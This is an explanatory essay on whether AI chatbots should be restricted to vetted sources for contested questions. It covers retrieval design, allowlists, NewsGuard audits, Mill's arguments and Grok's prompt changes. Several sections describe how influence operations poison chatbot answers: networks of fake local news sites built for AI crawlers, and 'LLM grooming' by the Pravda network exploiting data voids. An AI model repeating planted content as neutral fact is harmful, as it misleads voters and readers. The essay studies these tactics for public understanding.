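# Should AI systems be restricted to curated sources for contested questions?

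## How an AI system's sources can be restricted, and what makes a question contested

People ask AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what has warmed the climate, whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and whether a country should join the European Union. These questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about them or that experts disagree with a large part of the public. The company or public body responsible for an AI system can let it draw on any source to answer them, or restrict it to curated sources, which a person or institution has examined and approved in advance. The dispute over whether to restrict it is partly about who gets to approve the sources. It is also about engineering, because "restricting the sources" can mean several different measures, some of which restrict much less than the phrase suggests.

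### Where an answer gets its content

The program behind such a system is a large language model. It learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each round of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights (billions of internal numbers) to make the right continuation more likely. When training ends, the model has only these weights. It has no stored documents to look things up in, and nobody can open it and delete one.

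Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, a stage they call fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adds few facts but can change the model's answers a lot. Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, found in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved to the right on a political quiz since an earlier test. They judged fine-tuning the most likely reason.

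The other way a model gets content is retrieval, in which software fetches documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, works this way, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the steps. Software splits the government website's pages into sections and turns each section into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same to the user's question and picks the sections whose numbers are closest, giving extra weight to more current and relevant kinds of document. The model then receives the question, the chosen sections and an instruction to answer using only those sections. The draft answer goes through a further check before the user sees it.

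When a model can search the open web, it usually writes its own queries, reads the results and may search again. It may also not search at all. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude models search for news, prices and other things that change, but answer directly when a request draws on "stable knowledge", such as established facts and the fundamentals of science. So material from the web mixes with what the model learned in training, in proportions that a reader can't easily see. Even when the model has good documents, it uses its trained weights to interpret them and word its reply.

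### Four places to put the restriction

The earliest way to restrict an AI system's sources is to filter its training text. The maker can remove documents by topic, source or judged quality before training starts. This guarantees only that the model never trained on those documents. The model can still learn a claim from a removed page if a newspaper quotes it or a fact-checker rebuts it, and retrieval can bring the original page back when someone asks. The filter also affects every question at once, and the maker has to choose it long before knowing what people will be arguing about when they use the model. Changing it later means training the model again.

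A restriction on retrieval is easier to change. In its strictest form, a closed corpus, the system can retrieve only from a fixed, vetted collection of documents. A current example is GOV.UK Chat, which the Government Digital Service announced for the government's app in May 2026 (*Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). According to the agency's technical record of October 2025 (*DSIT*), there were over 700,000 pages of website content. About 100,000 of them entered the searchable store after a filter removed documents likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot.

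The closed corpus ensures that every page the model receives, and every page it should cite, comes from the approved set, but it doesn't ensure a correct answer. GOV.UK Chat uses an Anthropic model with its general training intact. The technical record describes a request that the model ignore that training, but the request doesn't remove it. The government's guidance for users, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), warns that AI tools can "hallucinate", or state falsehoods with confidence, and advises checking the linked pages. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. The standard was strict, and many of the failures were answers that dealt with only part of the question, not fabrications.

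A system limited to a closed corpus also can't answer questions that the corpus doesn't cover. Coverage, the share of questions that the permitted sources hold enough material to answer, can be low even in a careful collection. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, studied an Icelandic service on European affairs whose closed corpus held about 670 articles, all written by experts and approved by editors between 2011 and 2013. When the service prepared to reopen for a referendum in 2026, the model often had to reply that the archive didn't contain enough to answer. Where guidance is thin, the British agency would also rather GOV.UK Chat gave a partial answer or none than a misleading one.

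Users can also curate the sources themselves. Google's research tool NotebookLM, renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026 (Google, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*), answers from documents that the user has added. According to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, chat responses use only those sources, but the same help page lists web search among the tool's newer, experimental functions. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026), in *Do better research with NotebookLM*, explain that the tool can now look for web pages to add, and the user chooses which ones to include. A "closed" set of sources can therefore still be one that the user is able to open to the web.

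A filter inside the search tool is a looser restriction than a closed corpus. An allowlist names the only sites or documents that a system may retrieve, and a blocklist names those it may not. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, provides for either, with up to 100 domains on a list. Its sample request, about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows PubMed (an index of medical papers), a register of clinical trials, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The search software applies the list, so compliance depends on that software rather than on the model. One developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, that blocked sites had come through at a rate of 13 in 213. This is a single report, and those discussing it hadn't established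 the cause.

Even a perfect source filter doesn't change what the model learned in training. Search is optional by default in OpenAI's tool, so a model can answer a medical question from its weights without consulting the allowed sources, though a developer can make searching compulsory. Claude also tends to answer questions about established facts without searching, so an allowlist may have the least effect on answers about the settled science it was meant to protect. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, shows that restricting a chatbot to conservative sources does not necessarily make its answers conservative. The Brookings researchers found that it cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, and still came out left of centre on two political quizzes. However, many of the cited articles had little to do with the questions, and a quiz about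 preferences is a poor guide to factual answers.

Filters are also blunt because they match web addresses and can't assess individual pages. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, also publishes opinion pieces by members of the public. Every Vísir page that reviewers in the Icelandic study marked as untrustworthy was one of these pieces. An allowlist that includes Vísir's domain lets in both the opinion pieces and the newsroom's reporting. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a partial remedy. A developer can list one section of a site by its path, provided the site keeps that section under a path of its own. But this works only for searching, because Anthropic's separate tool for opening pages matches whole domains. Each tool also has its own list, so a developer who sets only one leaves the other tool without that restriction.

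The weakest measure is to tell the model in its instructions, called the prompt, to prefer certain sites. OpenAI's guide has a sample prompt, again about semaglutide, in which the developer asks the model to prioritise reliable sources, "e.g., WHO, CDC". Unlike the guide's earlier sample, in which software withholds every other site, this one leaves the model free to use any site. In the Icelandic study, stating a preference this way raised the share of citations to the preferred sites from 12% to just 21%. Asking for a search in the prompt also has no effect if the developer hasn't enabled the search tool, according to the version of OpenAI's *Web search* that covers its agent settings.

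Two cases involving Grok show that one person can quickly change an AI system's instructions about sources, and that the system may not follow even good instructions. In February 2025, users noticed a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Fortune, 2025). An xAI engineer said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it. The prompt for a later model, Grok 4, told it to use sources "representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. Its logs nonetheless showed it looking up Musk's own views on abortion and immigration, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Users could discover the first instruction only because xAI publishes its prompts. A filter in a developer's code is harder to detect, because OpenAI's tool can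 list every page the model consulted but not those the filter excluded.

### Why people disagree, and what "authoritative" then means

None of this settles which sources should go on the list. Telling a system to "use the authoritative source" doesn't settle it either, because what that means depends on why people disagree.

Climate scientists agree that human activity has warmed the planet, but many members of the public don't accept it. When experts agree on a question that the public disputes, the authoritative sources are those that report the expert finding faithfully, such as the assessments of the UN's climate panel. Whoever draws up the list can choose sources by that standard, and as long as the experts are right, the restriction sacrifices little accuracy. It can still limit readers' understanding, because someone who asks why sceptics doubt the finding needs to know what sceptics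 say, and the best evidence of that is on the pages the list excludes. Hiding those pages so that readers end up with truer beliefs is also what philosophers call epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, to improve what they believe or know.

Economists, by contrast, still disagree about how many jobs, if any, are lost when the minimum wage rises. When experts disagree, no single source holds the answer, and an allowlist with only one research institute on it favors one side. "Authoritative" has to mean the range of competent opinion, or a survey of the research that sets out that range fairly. Vetting sources one at a time can't ensure this because, as Einarsson and colleagues point out, every source behind an answer can pass inspection while the answer as a whole presents one side.

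Whether abortion should be legal is mainly a dispute about values. Lawyers can say what the law permits and doctors can say how risky a procedure is, but neither profession has special standing on the moral question. On that question, an authority can offer an accurate account of each position, and the best authority on what a church or campaign group believes is the group itself. But these groups' own pages are the most likely to fail a reliability test. The Icelandic reviewers' most common objections to web sources were that an outlet was partisan or that a page was an opinion piece. Those objections are reasonable for factual claims, but applying them to a question about values would exclude the parties to the dispute.

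Other contested questions concern facts that are still unfolding. In the summer of 2026, Iceland was preparing to vote on 29 August on whether to resume talks about joining the EU, and nobody could yet say in full what the EU would ask of it on, for example, fishing. The authoritative source in such a case is the most recent one and the closest to events. This is often an official body with a stake in the outcome, and its statements can go out of date within a week. Curated collections lag because vetting takes time, and the Icelandic archive lagged by thirteen years. On the open web, a subject can be a data void, meaning that so little reliable material exists on it that unreliable pages dominate the search results. Einarsson and colleagues think a small language in the middle of a contested referendum fits that description.

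Most real questions combine several kinds of question. "Should Iceland join the EU?" involves economic effects that experts dispute, a judgement about sovereignty that no expert can make for the voter, a negotiating position that may shift, and some plain misconceptions about what the EU does. A list of sources that suits one part will suit another badly. Someone also has to classify the question before choosing the sources, and that decision can be as contested as the question itself, since people who reject a scientific consensus often deny that there is one.

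Supporters of restricting AI systems to curated sources argue that an answer on a contested question can be no more trustworthy than its sources, and that most readers cannot check those sources themselves. Opponents reply that an approved list gives its maintainers power over what everyone else can read, including on matters where the list turns out to be wrong. Intermediate proposals would keep the web open but label sources by reliability, let readers set their own limits, or reserve strict lists for the kinds of question that have a settled answer.

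## The case for vetted sources

One reason to restrict AI systems to vetted sources is that sources vary widely in reliability. Someone who looks up a diabetes drug may find a clinical trial register and a Reddit thread on the same page of results, and few people would trust the two equally. Some organisations grade news sites for reliability. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used grades from one of them, Media Bias/Fact Check, to identify 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 that often publish falsehoods. Fifteen of the 710 were among the 10,000 most visited sites on the web, so a popular site is not necessarily a reliable one.

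A search engine lists these sources separately, so a reader can see that one link leads to a newspaper and the next to a campaign group. A chatbot reads the same pages and writes a single answer in one even tone. The Columbia Journalism Review warns that a chatbot can also mix real reporting with invented quotes, which a list of links would not do. Supporters of restriction conclude that the choice of sources matters more for a chatbot than for a search engine. An article in Lawfare argues that the greater threat "isn't what AI is creating but, rather, what it's absorbing and repeating".

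Models also do not weigh sources as a careful editor would. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, argues that chatbots tend to reflect "what is most widespread online, not what is most accurate". Its example is a false claim from June 2025 that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran, which spread so widely that chatbots treated it as fact. But an allowlist based on NewsGuard's own scores might not have excluded the claim. According to NewsGuard, the outlets that spread it included the Telegraph, which the company scores at 75 out of 100, and the Australian site News.com.au, which it scores at 100.

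### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

The best evidence that a composed answer hides differences between its sources comes from the 2026 American midterm elections. NewsGuard's analysts put election questions to seven chatbots and published the results in Politico on 25 September. The questions involved 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Another 7.7% figure covers the answers whose wording credited no source except a partisan site. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the analysts as writing that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

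In NewsGuard's test, ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. With only about 24 answers from each chatbot, the ranking could easily change in another test. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in finding that chatbots don't warn users about such sites, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. And because the questions involved sites the analysts picked, the overall rate of 48.2% is probably higher than ordinary voters would encounter. But the choice of questions can't easily explain why only one of the roughly 80 answers that cited a partisan site identified it as partisan.

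Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. If volume explains the gap, a political group can get more citations by publishing more articles, whatever their quality.

Supporters of restriction also argue that readers are bad at judging sources. Opponents can reply that each answer came with links, which a voter could have followed. The audit doesn't measure what readers do with links or what they end up believing, but it does show that following a link may not reveal who is behind a source. A voter who clicked through to The Alaska Independent or The Alaska Navigator, two of the publications in the Alaska Senate race, would have found what looked like a local newspaper. It took reporters at the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local paper, to find that American Independent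 Media was behind the first and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind the second.

This kind of disguise is older than chatbots. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre at Columbia University, has followed Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 sites that claims to fill the gap left by shrinking local papers. With chatbots, such a site no longer needs to attract human readers.

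### Text written for machines

In October 2026, less than two weeks before the election, the American public broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, as the candidate with the most detailed published plan, and cited a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that the Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The digital security firm VisionHeight had traced a group of 37 sites, 10 of which, including the Beacon, each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race.

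Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes how these sites were built with chatbots in mind. They explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Many articles were written as questions and answers, and every site had a plain-text index of its articles formatted for language models, which most websites lack. The operator set up all 37 sites on 15 September and registered all but one of them within eight minutes. NPR never found out who the operator was. McCann didn't respond to its questions, and another of the promoted candidates said she did not know who ran the sites.

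NPR asked 37 questions on 22 and 23 October, when the sites were about five weeks old. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. Google's Gemini never cited it, though it declined to answer seven times. The sites didn't appear on the first page of Google's search results. NPR asked each question only once, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. After OpenAI replied to its findings, NPR ran one query five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

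An allowlist would have stopped this, since nobody vetting sources would have approved a site with no known owner and a single subject. A blocklist would have stopped it only after someone had noticed the sites and added them. Google did well using a different method. It said that its AI features build on search rankings designed to block spam, and that it had acted against a policy violation after one of the sites appeared high in its results in early October. Google is also deciding which sources count, but it does so by ranking pages rather than approving them beforehand. This method doesn't catch everything either, as Gemini had cited partisan lookalikes in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's audit a month earlier.

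Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns can reasonably try to get chatbots to pick up their message, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. She also described a "competition for curation", in which opposition researchers work just as hard to make sure chatbots find damaging material about a candidate. On this view, someone still chooses a chatbot's sources when there is no approved list, and it is often whoever has the strongest motive. Supporters of restriction see this as the best reply to the complaint that a list gives power to the people who keep it.

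Planting false claims on the web can also take little effort. Gadget Review's *Google's AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* recounts how a journalist wrote one blog post claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater. Within 24 hours, Google's AI search features were repeating the claim. Nobody else had much reason to write about his hot-dog record, so his post had no competition.

### The Pravda network and data voids

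It is less clear whether a campaign can do the same on a subject as heavily covered as the war in Ukraine. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard believed that the network was trying to influence chatbots' answers more than to persuade people directly. NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for the suspected tactic of flooding the web with text in the hope that it enters a model's training data or the search results a chatbot reads.

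*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a follow-up study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, disputes both the figure and the explanation. It faults NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The researchers ran their own test on 22 April 2025 with 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known and widely debunked claims, and five matched details that appeared only in Pravda's stories. In both Manchester and Bern, the researchers put each prompt to four chatbots, in four separate sessions per chatbot, and collected 416 answers.

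Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), only four of which used them to support a false claim. All 34 came from narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's set and 20 that the researchers had matched to Pravda's stories. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared across all kinds of questions. They instead attribute the links to data voids, where a chatbot uses whatever it can find.

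The study is small, and its two explanations overlap. A claim that appears only in Pravda's stories is a data void partly because Pravda invented it, and the researchers accept that some voids may be artificial. Their claim that an ordinary user is unlikely to encounter Pravda is better supported, since doing so takes a very specific question on a poorly covered topic. But about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing it were still harmful, because they presented the site's claims as one side of "conflicting reports" and so made fabrications seem more credible.

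If data voids are the cause, a vetted list solves only half the problem. It keeps Pravda out but doesn't supply the missing article, so the system will have no answer to give, much as the Icelandic service often had to reply that its archive was too thin. Giving no answer is clearly better than repeating a false story about a biological laboratory, but it is less obviously better for someone choosing a city councillor. When NPR asked about five Michigan council candidates whom the network's Wolverine State Report covered, ChatGPT cited that site all five times, quite possibly because hardly anyone else had written about them. The follow-up study recommends paying for more good reporting and having search engines put warnings on queries where reliable material is scarce.

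Bad sources also explain only some of the errors that chatbots make. For *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) asked three chatbots 28 questions about the war in Ukraine, four times each, in October 2023. Depending on the chatbot, between 27% and 44% of the answers differed at least partly from what three experts had defined as accurate. Yet less than 1% of the references given by one chatbot, Perplexity, were to outlets tied to the Kremlin, while around 60% were to Western news media and non-governmental organisations. One possible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that a chatbot may draw on a Reuters article debunking a claim, repeat the claim without the debunking, and attribute it to Reuters. Current models are far better at interpreting sources than those of 2023, but a list of approved sources would not have prevented that mistake.

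### Which sites keep AI crawlers out

The part of the web open to AI companies may be getting worse, which gives supporters of restriction another reason to distrust it. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected these files from the news sites they had sorted by reliability. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. By May 2025, about 45% of reputable sites barred ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages when a user's request calls for them, rather than to collect training text.

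These numbers describe publishers' requests, which crawlers can ignore, though earlier research cited by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the major AI crawlers generally comply. Some sites go further and block any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. Reputable and misinformation sites blocked Anthropic's main crawler, ClaudeBot, at nearly the same rate (24.8% and 25.6%). Nobody outside the companies can see which sites end up in the training data. So the study shows that reliable publishers are more likely to opt out, but not that chatbots have learned or retrieved more falsehoods as a result.

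The finding is also a problem for vetted lists. If the best newspapers block an AI company's crawler, adding them to an allowlist achieves nothing until the company gets their permission, which it may have to pay for. A developer who can't pay is left with approved sources that are free to use, such as government sites, which will suit some contested questions much better than others.

### How chatbots handle known falsehoods

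The strongest evidence against the case for restriction comes partly from NewsGuard, which has also supplied evidence for it. In the summer of 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots pointed out that the premise was faulty.

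NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the chatbots' answers debunked the false stories, meaning that they opened by correcting the falsehood, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The four search engines tested failed to challenge the stories more often than the chatbots did, even though a page of results passed if it held at least one relevant link that did not uncritically repeat the story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those of Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them.

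NewsGuard sells warnings about unreliable sources, so it had little to gain from this result, which makes the finding easier to believe. It also weakens NewsGuard's account from the year before. In 2025, TIME reported, NewsGuard tested 10 chatbots and concluded that they had become more likely to repeat falsehoods about the news as they gained the ability to search the web. According to Gadget Review, the rate had risen from 18% to 35%. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so the difference between them doesn't show that chatbots improved. But the later test does show that a chatbot can search an open web full of propaganda and still usually answer accurately.

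Access to doubtful pages sometimes seems to help. When the testers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR of cases where the only rebuttal of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it and passed it on. Few people compiling an English-language allowlist would think to include such a page.

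Source quality still mattered in the test. Claude's answers were more likely to cite state-aligned sources when they failed to debunk a story than when they succeeded. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Meta AI told the testers that a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France came from the magazine Le Point, which never ran it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

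The August test and the election audits measured different failings, so their results don't contradict each other. A false story from a foreign government tends to attract fact-checkers, whose rebuttals a chatbot can then find. Nobody is likely to fact-check the Kalamazoo Beacon's articles about Sean McCann, which may contain no false sentences. Most sites in that network link to sources such as congressional voting records, but the sites conceal who is behind them. In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots that deal well with falsehoods almost never pointed this out.

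So the case for restriction is weak on subjects that fact-checkers have already covered, and much stronger on subjects that have little coverage and that somebody has a motive to publish about. Even there, labeling a site with its sponsor's name might do as much good as excluding it, but only if someone knows who the sponsor is, and nobody knew who sponsored the 37 sites.

### Who answers for the citation

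Part of the case for vetted sources concerns who checks the answers, and doesn't depend on how often chatbots go wrong. When NPR asked OpenAI about the fake local papers, the company said ChatGPT cites a range of sources "so people can explore and make their own judgements". Microsoft said it encourages users of its AI summaries to review the sources for accuracy. Both companies leave the checking to the reader, which is defensible for a general search tool.

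Citing unvetted sources is especially hard to defend for a tax office, a health service or a public broadcaster. People may act on what a government chatbot says because the government runs it, and they can reasonably complain if it sends them to an anonymous site. GOV.UK Chat avoids the problem by citing the government's own pages, which officials can correct. A broadcaster that wouldn't put the Kalamazoo Beacon on air has the same reason to keep it out of its chatbot's answers. Such an institution can decline to vouch for pages it hasn't examined without claiming that other sources are bad for its readers, who remain free to look elsewhere.

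That reasoning applies poorly to ChatGPT or Gemini, which many people use to reach the whole web. By the same reasoning, an institution that lets a model write its answers is responsible for those sentences as well as the pages it approved. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, whose paper NPR describes, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

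## The case against a vetted list

Opponents of vetted lists can accept that much of the web is unreliable. They object that someone has to choose the reliable part, and that whoever does so may be mistaken or may care about something other than accuracy. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument about the danger of mistakes, in *On Liberty* (1859). He was writing about governments and majorities that silence an opinion. Not all of his arguments apply to a chatbot limited to approved sources, which silences nobody because the pages it leaves out stay online.

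### Mill's arguments, applied to a source left out

Mill began with the possibility that the silenced opinion is true. People who suppress it because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as infallible. He considered the objection that governments also levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement. He answered that people may act on a belief when others have been free to challenge it and have failed to refute it, but that preventing the challenge removes this reason for confidence.

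Climate sceptics can still publish when a chatbot leaves out their pages, and scientists can still answer them. An allowlist based on the outcome of that debate therefore relies on the open discussion Mill recommended. His argument counts more strongly against the list if the chatbot is the only place where most people would have met the objection, because he wrote that facts and arguments must be "brought before" the mind to have any effect on it. According to Brookings, researchers have found that people are less likely to click on links when a search gives them an AI summary, so a page left out of the summary may reach too few people to correct many errors.

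A defender of lists might argue that ordinary readers don't need to see the objections as long as the vetters have studied them. Mill saw this arrangement in the Catholic Church, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to refute them but required the laity to get special permission. He replied that the public still needs some assurance that the refutations work, and that objectors must have a chance to show where the refutations fail. An appeals process partly provides that chance. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company lets publishers respond to its findings before it publishes a rating, and prints relevant comments alongside the score.

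Mill also argued that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. His examples were long-standing political disputes, such as property against equality and competition against co-operation. He thought few people are impartial enough to weigh both sides alone, so each side needs its own advocates. He called "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth "the formidable evil" because people who hear only one side harden in their errors. A chatbot that leaves out one side of a dispute without saying so closely fits that description.

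This argument applies well to the minimum wage and hardly at all to the invented story that Ukraine had bombed its own monastery. It also counts only against one-sided lists, so an allowlist that included good economists from both camps would avoid the objection. In practice, though, a list is likely to lean towards established opinion. Mill thought the minority view deserved the most encouragement because it represents neglected interests. Vetters who go by reputation will tend to favour the majority view, since minority views have fewer well-known outlets.

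Mill's remaining argument applies even when the accepted view is entirely true, which makes it the most awkward for people who want strict lists only for settled science. People who never hear a view challenged, he wrote, hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They can't explain why it is right and may abandon it at the first plausible objection. He made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, but not for natural science, where people need to know why rival explanations fail. Someone who has only read that human activity is warming the climate may be unable to answer a colleague who says the sun is responsible.

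Mill thought people had to hear objections from "persons who actually believe them", not just from teachers who present them together with the rebuttals. Chatbots are bad at this whether their sources are open or closed, since they put everyone's case into their own words, though an open system can at least link to the sceptic's own page. But Mill also recommended that where there are no real opponents, people should imagine them and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could devise. A language model can do that from its training, without retrieving anything, so even a chatbot with a strict allowlist could put the sceptic's case when asked, though it would miss any arguments sceptics had made since it was trained.

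Mill supported these claims with historical examples rather than measurements. His main example of dead dogma was the Christians of his own day, who professed maxims about poverty and forgiveness that they didn't follow. He admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, and said that its benefits go to calmer bystanders. We can't tell from his argument how many of a chatbot's users are calm bystanders.

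### The power to choose what people read

A list can also be dangerous because it gives its keeper power. In *AI Shouldn’t Decide What’s True*, Bailey and Schneider (2023) start from the same fact as supporters of restriction, that a chatbot writes one answer instead of returning a page of links. They conclude that nobody should treat an AI system as an arbiter of truth, partly because an authoritarian government or an irresponsible company could build its own views into one.

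The 2021 paper *Truthful AI*, by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposed standards of truth for AI and institutions to judge whether AI systems meet them. But it also warned that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. A source list may be easier to capture than a body that judges individual claims, because one entry on a blocklist removes everything a publisher has written.

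Giving the list to a neutral keeper can't solve the problem, because no such keeper exists. According to Stanford work published in June 2025 and described by the Brookings researchers, an AI system cannot be perfectly neutral politically. Its training text is biased, users' questions add more bias, and even a moderate position is political. A committee choosing sources faces the same difficulty, because it has to decide which disputes have two respectable sides.

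### Grok's instructions

In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which shows how little it takes to exclude a whole class of sources. The Latin Times reproduces a post by a user who found the line in the part of the prompt about search results. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee who he said hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", Fortune reported. He added that Musk had played no part. The Decoder (2025) quotes him as calling the change "obviously not in line with our values".

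The instruction excluded sources for reaching a particular conclusion about two men, one of whom owned xAI, regardless of how reliable the sources were. The public has only xAI's word for who made the decision, though anyone could read the instruction in the company's open prompts.

Later changes to Grok came from higher up at xAI. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI altered the prompt again that July, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. According to Brookings, a user asked Grok that month to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The version he released the next day named low birth rates instead.

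### Government rules in China and the United States

China writes political limits into its requirements for training text. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The committee's document requires companies to assess each source before collecting text from it and to reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the national image count as harmful, alongside pornography and the promotion of terrorism.

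The threshold applies to the source as a whole, so a newspaper with six articles in every hundred on forbidden political subjects would fail, and the company would lose the other 94 as well. The committee published this rule, but users of a Chinese chatbot can't learn from it which newspapers the chatbot's maker rejected.

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts. The order is public and far milder than the Chinese requirements. It doesn't name any forbidden sources, and companies can still sell whatever models they like to everyone else.

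According to Brookings, the order's definition of bias includes concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. How far systemic racism explains differences between Americans' lives is contested, but the order treats one side's vocabulary as a defect. A supplier seeking federal contracts therefore has a motive to rely less on sources that use that vocabulary. The Brookings researchers found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become more conservative in response to politics in Washington, but they ran their tests in 2025, before agencies had put the new terms into their contracts.

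### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States also has a long-running fight over a private company's list. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes falsehoods and whether it reveals its owners. In June 2026 the company launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that answers only from 12,000 publishers it has rated reliable. NewsGuard (2026) describes these publishers as a "big tent" of newspapers, think tanks, local governments and opinion sites from across the political spectrum.

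Conservative critics don't accept that the people choosing the sources are neutral. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* reports that NewsGuard gives the Chinese state-owned China Daily a score of 44.5 and the conservative American outlet Newsmax a 20. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, called the comparison cherry-picking. Fox News and the New York Post, both conservative, score well above China Daily, and Fox News scores 20 points higher than the left-leaning MSNBC.

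Skibinski conceded that because NewsGuard counts a claim as false only when clear evidence contradicts it, a government that suppresses evidence can protect the scores of its own media. This matters more for a system that weights sources by score than for an allowlist with a cut-off, which would presumably exclude both China Daily and Newsmax.

Average scores can't show whether the raters are biased. The Washington Free Beacon cites several studies in which left-leaning outlets scored higher on average, while Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the charge of anti-conservative bias has no firm empirical basis. A gap between the averages could come from prejudice or from real differences in accuracy. Telling these apart would require an independent measure of accuracy, and its makers would also be accused of bias.

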